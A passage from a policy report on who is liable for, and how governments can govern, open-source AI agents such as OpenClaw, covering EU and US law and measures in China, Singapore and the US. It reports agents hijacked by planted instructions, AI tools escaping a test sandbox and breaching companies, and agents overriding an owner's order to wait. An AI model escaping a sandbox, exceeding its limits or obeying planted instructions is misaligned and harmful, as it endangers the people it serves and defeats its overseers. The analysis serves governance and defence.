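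The Directive matters much more if someone gets hurt. Suppose the agent replaces an out-of-stock sauce with one that contains peanuts, the staff miss the change, and a wedding guest has an allergic reaction. A "manufacturer" can be someone who develops a product for their own use, and the Directive can cover that product once it is first used commercially. The caterer could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of its own agent, even if the defect was in the volunteers' library.

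The model company might also be liable, because the agent can't work without its service. If a stranger had planted the instruction to change the sauce, that wouldn't reduce either company's liability, as long as a defect in the agent also helped cause the injury.

The guest would still have to prove that the agent was defective and caused the reaction, but a court could order the companies to hand over evidence such as the agent's logs. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume a defect once the guest had shown that one was likely.

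### The same caterer in Ohio

In the United States, too, the wholesaler would begin with the contract. Nearly every state has a law, based on a 1999 model act, that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* goes too far, at least for a simple purchase like this one, when it argues that agents break every assumption behind commerce law. A court might still release the caterer if the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake.

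The National Law Review lists liability for an agent's unauthorised purchases as an unsettled question. The caterer would have trouble arguing that its order was unauthorised, because it asked the agent to buy these glasses and gave it a card.

It couldn't easily blame the software either. In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, so a program doesn't qualify. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) concludes from this that a company is responsible for everything its AI agent says. The case is weak support for such a broad rule, because it was a small claim about a chatbot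 that only answered questions, and the decision doesn't bind American courts.

A company that supplies AI software can still be an agent in the legal sense. In a discrimination case against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, a court let the claims proceed on the theory that the company's tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, according to PYMNTS. That theory could make Workday directly liable alongside the employers. It would be much harder to apply to volunteers who wrote open-source code and didn't know that the business using it existed.

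To recover its money through a negligence claim, the caterer would have to show that someone owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the loss. The skill's author made an obvious mistake, but American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability cases if nobody has been hurt and no other property has been damaged. This rule would probably defeat the caterer's claims against the author, the volunteers and the model company. The caterer's customers could sue it over the leak, though many courts would want evidence of concrete harm, such as identity theft.

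Courts may also come to expect more care from firms that use agents. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that precautions that seem adequate now could count as negligent once the industry settles on firmer standards. OpenAI's dots already need the user's approval before they pay, so a judge might well ask why the caterer's agent didn't need approval too.

Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute defective products, so it is unlikely to cover the volunteers. Florida's attorney general has made such a claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The result could affect what model companies owe the public, but it would have little bearing on the caterer's own financial loss.

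Criminal law is poorly suited to accidents caused by agents. In July 2026, as Techdirt recounts, OpenAI's tools escaped from a test sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three companies during security tests. Lawyers mostly doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had violated the main federal anti-hacking law, because it requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in. The Ninth Circuit's preliminary ruling on Perplexity also treats the agent as a tool, so prosecutors would have to find a person or company that meant to gain access.

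### What a licence can disclaim

The MIT licence provides software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for claims that arise from it. American courts would probably uphold this disclaimer against the caterer, which accepted the terms and paid nothing. They are much less willing to protect someone who caused harm deliberately, and often won't protect someone who was extremely careless. A criminal who hid malware in the skill couldn't rely on the disclaimer, though finding the person behind the username might be impossible.

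A licence also can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it, such as the caterer's customers or the injured wedding guest. In the EU, a contract can't reduce the compensation that the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person.

The Directive bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability only for harm it covers, so the model company can still limit what it owes the caterer for a bad order. Reed Smith, another law firm, overstates the ban when it writes that companies can't exclude or limit their liability for software defects. Goryachev cites an insurance-industry report that standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the caterer paid €40 a month for the model, the cap would be €480, about 1% of the price of the glasses.

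The caterer has no such contract for the library or the skill. In a second note on the AI Act, Orrick warns that users of open-source AI may have no one who offers them a warranty or promises to cover their losses.

### When the maintainers sell hosting

Suppose the library's volunteers form a company that charges a monthly fee to run the caterer's agent in its cloud, much as Browser Use does. The service is commercial, so the exemption in the Product Liability Directive no longer covers it. If the company supplies the complete agent under its own name, it is also a provider under the AI Act. Because the company handles the customer file on the caterer's behalf, the GDPR also requires it to keep the file secure, and it can be liable if it doesn't.

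The Cyber Resilience Act covers a cloud service if the maker of an installed program designed the service and the program needs it to work. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud computing services in general, but it mostly applies to medium-sized and larger companies.

Selling hosting may also make the free library commercial. The Act's preamble lists several signs of commercial activity, including charging more than cost for technical support and offering a platform through which the maker monetises other services. Browser Use's library calls the company's paid model and cloud browser by default, so a regulator would have a good argument that the company monetises the library. That argument would hold even if some developers change the settings and pay nothing, because commercial supply can be free of charge.

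The OpenClaw Foundation is in a better position because accepting donations without intending to make a profit isn't a commercial activity, and the Act doesn't cover a non-profit's development work if the organisation spends its surplus on non-profit aims.

Small software companies get one concession under the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer that builds their code into its own product can agree in advance not to reclaim from them any compensation it pays. An injured person can still claim from the small company directly, so the company may need insurance as soon as it starts charging for its software.

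### Who is left with the loss

The caterer is still responsible, and the wholesaler and customers know to sue it, but it has almost nobody to share the cost with. If €43,200 bankrupts it, the wholesaler may recover only part of the money and the 900 customers very little.

A closed agent wouldn't necessarily improve this, because its vendor could also cap damages at a year's fees. The caterer would have a company to complain to and perhaps a promise to cover some kinds of loss. An approval step that stopped the order might be more useful.

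Others share legal responsibility with whoever deploys the agent. The model company has its own duties under the AI Act, a paid host is responsible for its own security failures, and a criminal who writes a malicious skill is liable if anyone can identify them.

British banks often have to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that a payment may still be legally authorised if the fraudster deceives the customer's agent instead, even though the customer made no judgement at the time. The rules on deception and reasonable care assume a human decision, so it's unclear whether the customer or the bank would bear the loss.

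Private users have fewer duties than firms. The AI Act's deployer duties don't apply to purely personal use, the GDPR generally exempts household activities, and the volunteers who wrote the code are also exempt from most product rules. In Australia, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. If this had happened in Dublin, the stranger could have complained to the gym or tried to sue the agent's user, though few people would sue over a missed gym class.

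## Which governance measures can reach freely available agent tools?

Governments have little control over freely available agent code once someone has published it, but they have more control over where people use it. An employer can forbid a modified copy of OpenClaw as well as the original, and a model company can close the account that either one uses. China and Singapore have aimed their OpenClaw measures mainly at users and the organisations they work for. The United States has relied on voluntary standards and on promises from six large companies. There is little evidence so far that any of these measures has prevented harm.

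### Why copies escape

A law could require OpenClaw's maintainers to put an approval step before every payment. Even if they complied, a programmer in another country could copy the code the next day, delete the step and publish the result under a new name. The MIT licence allows all of this. People who installed the new version would have no approval step, and the regulator would have to find a programmer who may have given only a username.

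The maintainers could adopt a new licence that forbids people to remove the safeguard, but it wouldn't help much, because someone willing to break into a bank would ignore it. The licence would also cover only later versions, since everyone keeps their rights to the versions already published. And OpenClaw would no longer be open source in the usual sense.

Lawmakers could instead make everyone who changes and distributes the code responsible for their own version. That should work reasonably well for companies, because regulators know where to find them. Tencent, Alibaba and the AI developers Moonshot and MiniMax have all released modified versions of OpenClaw that are simple to install, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story. But regulators may never find an anonymous programmer who does the same.

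Most people probably never edit the code they install. Requiring the main project, or the companies that repackage it, to include safeguards could therefore prevent many accidents while doing very little about deliberate misuse. Someone running 500 fake accounts will delete a safeguard that gets in the way, whereas a restaurant owner may not know it exists.

### China restricts and subsidises

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to anonymous sources cited by The Star. The sources said some notices banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. One source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Several organisations had to report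 existing installations for checks and possible removal.

Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* also reports that the central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance. The word "bans" in that headline is too strong for the notices that only required approval.

In the same weeks, agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups building on OpenClaw. The two policies can be reconciled, because a state bank has far more to lose from a hijacked agent than a start-up does. The wording of a workplace ban matters when so many copies are in circulation. An employee could argue that a notice naming only OpenClaw doesn't cover MaxClaw, the agent MiniMax built on it.

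On March 22, China's national computer emergency centre and an industry association published advice on OpenClaw for ordinary users and cloud companies. They told users to run it on a separate device, a virtual machine or a container, without administrator rights or private data (CGTN, 2026). They told cloud companies to assess and strengthen the servers they rent out. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that a security centre under the Ministry of Public Security had warned nine days earlier that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. The advice to cloud companies may reduce this exposure more than the advice to users, since one company can protect thousands of servers whichever version of the agent its customers run.

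Three national bodies in China then issued a policy document on agents in general, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced on May 8. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the duties depend on what an agent does. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require official filings, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the government relies mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

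A company can't escape such a system by copying code. A medical assistant built on a renamed version of OpenClaw would face the same duties as one built on the original. Geopolitechs expects that companies selling agents for health care or finance will need testing records, outside evaluations and a way to trace what the agent did. A two-person firm might not be able to afford these. In a recall, a regulator can make a company withdraw its product or tell a hospital to stop using it, but can't retrieve the code from thousands of private computers.

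Much of the document is a plan rather than a set of rules. It proposes to "explore" registration platforms for agents and shared warnings about unsafe components, and it encourages companies and universities to contribute to open-source agent frameworks. An official who answered questions about it cited a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes Chinese measures on agents in July 2026 as part of a shift towards more detailed, risk-based rules.

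### Singapore advises whoever runs the agent

Singapore has published advice instead of restrictions. In its May 14 case study, IMDA applied the country's general framework for AI agents to OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of government bodies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

To limit privileges, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. An agent that manages a calendar, for example, does not need access to the company's code. For isolation, IMDA recommends running agents on a separate device or cloud machine, and warns that a container alone may not be enough because containers share parts of the underlying system.

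IMDA wants software outside the model to enforce approvals, and users to test them. For example, a user can ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. The agent should also have no access to its own off switch, network limits or logs.

Owners could easily miss that OpenClaw kept its logs in a temporary folder, which the computer cleared at every restart. Someone who restarted the machine after a strange incident could therefore erase the best record of what had happened. IMDA advises owners to move the logs to a permanent folder and, after a break-in, to rebuild the agent from a clean copy instead of just restarting it.

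Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) sorted this advice into one list for individuals and a longer one for organisations. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), CSA also tells organisations to check for themselves whether variants such as NanoClaw and NemoClaw meet their needs. The advice still applies to copies of the software because it concerns how people run an agent, not who wrote it, but organisations have to check each new variant.

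These recommendations are voluntary. A home user can create a limited account for the agent in a few minutes. CSA also asks organisations to filter the agent's outgoing traffic and issue it short-lived passwords from a secure store, which requires someone with the skills to run both. Neither agency offers a simpler version for very small firms. The recommendations are sensible, and several would have limited the OpenClaw failures described earlier, but they are based on practitioners' experience, not on trials that measured how much each one helps.

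### American standards and six signatures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme will produce voluntary guidelines, encourage open protocols and fund research into agent identity. Its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance", so the US government, like China's, wants to promote agents as well as make them safer.

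Anyone can ignore a voluntary standard, including people who modify an open-source agent. Contracts can still give standards some force, for example if a hospital buys only agents that meet them. Protocols have a further advantage, because a modified agent that departs from one may stop working with other people's tools.

The programme's work on identity addresses a problem in many workplaces, where employees let agents log in with the employees' passwords. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every log. If customer records are deleted, an investigator can't tell whether the employee or the agent deleted them. Members of the foundation reported seeing this password sharing at private equity firms.

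NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asks how organisations should identify agents and what information that identity needs to include. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that NIST plans to adapt existing login standards. Logs would connect each action to the agent's identity and then to the person who gave the agent permission.

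Work on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on the subject, appeared only in late October. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

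The best-known American commitments came on September 29, when six companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

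Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The OpenClaw Foundation, Browser Use and DeepSeek did not. The accord could still affect many open agents indirectly, because most of them call a model from one of the six signatories, and making a model safer makes it safer in any framework that uses it. It doesn't affect agents that run on DeepSeek, which most of the ARTEX attackers used.

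### Measures at other points

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Can a modified copy escape? | Cost to small developers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | The main project and companies that repackage it | Yes, easily | Low | No figures on how many users keep them |
| Vetting of skills | The library's operator | Yes, by using another library | High for the library, low for authors | Researchers found fewer malicious skills after scanning began |
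| Funding for maintainers | Projects that accept it | Its users miss the fixes unless it adopts them | None | Audits have led to fixes |
| Monitoring by model providers | Users of hosted models | Only by changing provider or running a model locally | Low | Providers have closed attackers' accounts |
| Agent identity | Organisations that issue accounts | Not inside the organisation, but often on the open web | Moderate | Mostly proposals |
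| Workplace rules | Employees | Only if staff hide it | Low, apart from lost customers | Some staff install agents without permission |
| Incident reporting | Companies that take part or have a legal duty | Yes, if its owner stays silent | Low to moderate | Too early to tell |
| Documentation duties | Developers whom a regulator can identify | Yes, and the old documents may no longer fit | High without automatic tools | Voluntary disclosure has left large gaps |

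Safer defaults take little work and would help beginners most. IMDA argues that accepting OpenClaw's risks should be "an intentional decision", but owners can't make that decision about a setting they never saw. A duty may be most useful if it falls on the companies that repackage OpenClaw. A large firm with a one-click version chooses the settings for all its customers and can afford to test them, unlike a volunteer who posts a small change.

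Vetting skills takes far more work. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) describes a library called OpenTools that scans submitted code, without running it, for signs such as access to passwords, network connections and hidden keys. Maintainers then test selected tools on their own machines, and a person decides whether to accept each one. Agents did better at tasks with OpenTools than with an older library, by 6% to 22% in relative terms, but OpenTools had 42 tools against 13, so the wider choice may account for much of the gain. The experiments did not measure how many malicious tools the checks caught.

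ClawHub would struggle to review every skill this way. In the first half of February 2026, it gained about 520 skills a day. If a person needed 20 minutes to review each one, the library would have needed 22 full-time reviewers working every day to keep up. Code scanners could miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. A library could ask for human review only when a skill requests broad access or comes from an unknown publisher, though criminals would soon learn what triggers a review.

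Funding can pay for some of that labour and for security fixes. NIST points to a National Science Foundation programme that invests in the security of open-source projects, including the protocols agents use. A fix in the original code can also benefit every copy whose maintainer adopts it, but funding can't make owners install the update.

Monitoring by model providers works with any harness, because the provider sees the requests whichever software sent them. But it requires providers to examine what their customers are doing, and it gives a lot of power to companies that sell competing agents. When Anthropic stopped OpenClaw users from drawing on their Claude subscriptions, it gave cost as the reason, but a provider could use a misuse rule to restrict a competing tool in much the same way. Small developers would need a clear explanation and some way to appeal.

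Agent identities and workplace rules are most useful together. If a firm gives each approved agent its own login and blocks the rest, a modified copy without a login can't access the firm's systems. Employees can defeat this by giving the agent their own password, which is why NIST warns against sharing credentials with agents. On the open web, a registry would keep out unregistered copies only if websites refused them, and refusing them would favour large developers, as lists of approved agents do.

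Incident reports could provide some of the missing evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary steps, including telling affected parties, the government and the public. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take.

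This definition would arguably cover an agent that empties an inbox after its owner told it to wait. It would exclude an agent that leaks an inbox because of a planted instruction, since an attacker directed the leak, and an ARTEX attack, since the operator wanted it. A reporting system for open agents would also need to cover hijacking and misuse, and to give small users a short form and some reason to fill it in.

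Documentation duties are hardest on volunteers, whom EU law largely exempts. Software can produce some of the documentation, as OpenTools does with a card for each tool that lists its origin, known limits, risks and test history. But a card describes only one version of a tool, and someone who changes the code can leave the old card attached.

### The case for holding some tools back

ARTEX is the best argument for restricting release, because attackers adopted it soon after publication and it was removed too late. Few people need such a framework except to test security. If the developer had given ARTEX only to known security teams at first, some attackers would have built or found a substitute, but others might have given up or lost several months. Defenders could have used those months to fix the flaws it exploits.

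Restricting tools to known security teams harms competition, because someone has to decide who qualifies. Large security firms would qualify easily, but a freelance tester or a small hospital might not, even though they gain most from a free tool. Requiring a licence to publish would be even worse for competition if it also covered general frameworks, since companies that sell closed agents could afford to apply and most volunteers couldn't.

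There would also be less scrutiny, because researchers can study a published attack tool more easily than a private one. A developer could preserve some of that scrutiny by giving independent researchers early access instead of publishing the tool to everyone.

Enforcement is the hardest part of restricting these tools. A national rule wouldn't bind a developer abroad, and similar frameworks are already available. It is also unclear which tools a restriction should cover, since a general harness with a strong model and a well-written skill could do some of what ARTEX does, and a skill may be only a page of text. There is therefore a reasonable case for restricting a new tool that contains a lot of expertise in attacking networks, if the developer acts before publishing it, but the case for restricting general tools such as OpenClaw or Browser Use is weak.

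### The case for governing use

One argument for regulating use is that breaking into a network or stealing from a customer is illegal whatever software someone uses. Rules about use apply to an agent in a bank or a hospital even if its code has been renamed, and they don't burden a hobbyist with a calendar assistant. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think people can control agents with computing quotas, spending ceilings, access permissions and the ability to shut them down. For example, a card with a €2,000 limit would have stopped the caterer's €43,200 order for wine glasses, whichever harness the agent used.

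This approach can also hurt competition. If every clinic has to test and document its own agent, many will buy one from a large vendor that supplies the paperwork. Regulators could reduce the burden by publishing standard tests and accepting one set of results for all clinics that use the same version with the same settings.

Scrutiny is also limited because regulators see only what users report or what model companies and hosts can observe. More monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would still miss people who run the model privately, and it would take away much of the privacy that leads people to run their own agents.

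Enforcement works well against a bank but badly against a criminal in another country. A caterer will set a spending limit because it wants to stay in business, but the ARTEX attackers had no such reason. Rules about use mostly apply to attackers like these after the damage is done, and only if the police can find them. Their targets have to rely on protections they control themselves, such as strong logins and prompt software updates, which work equally well whether the attacker uses an open framework, a closed product or a private tool unknown to regulators.
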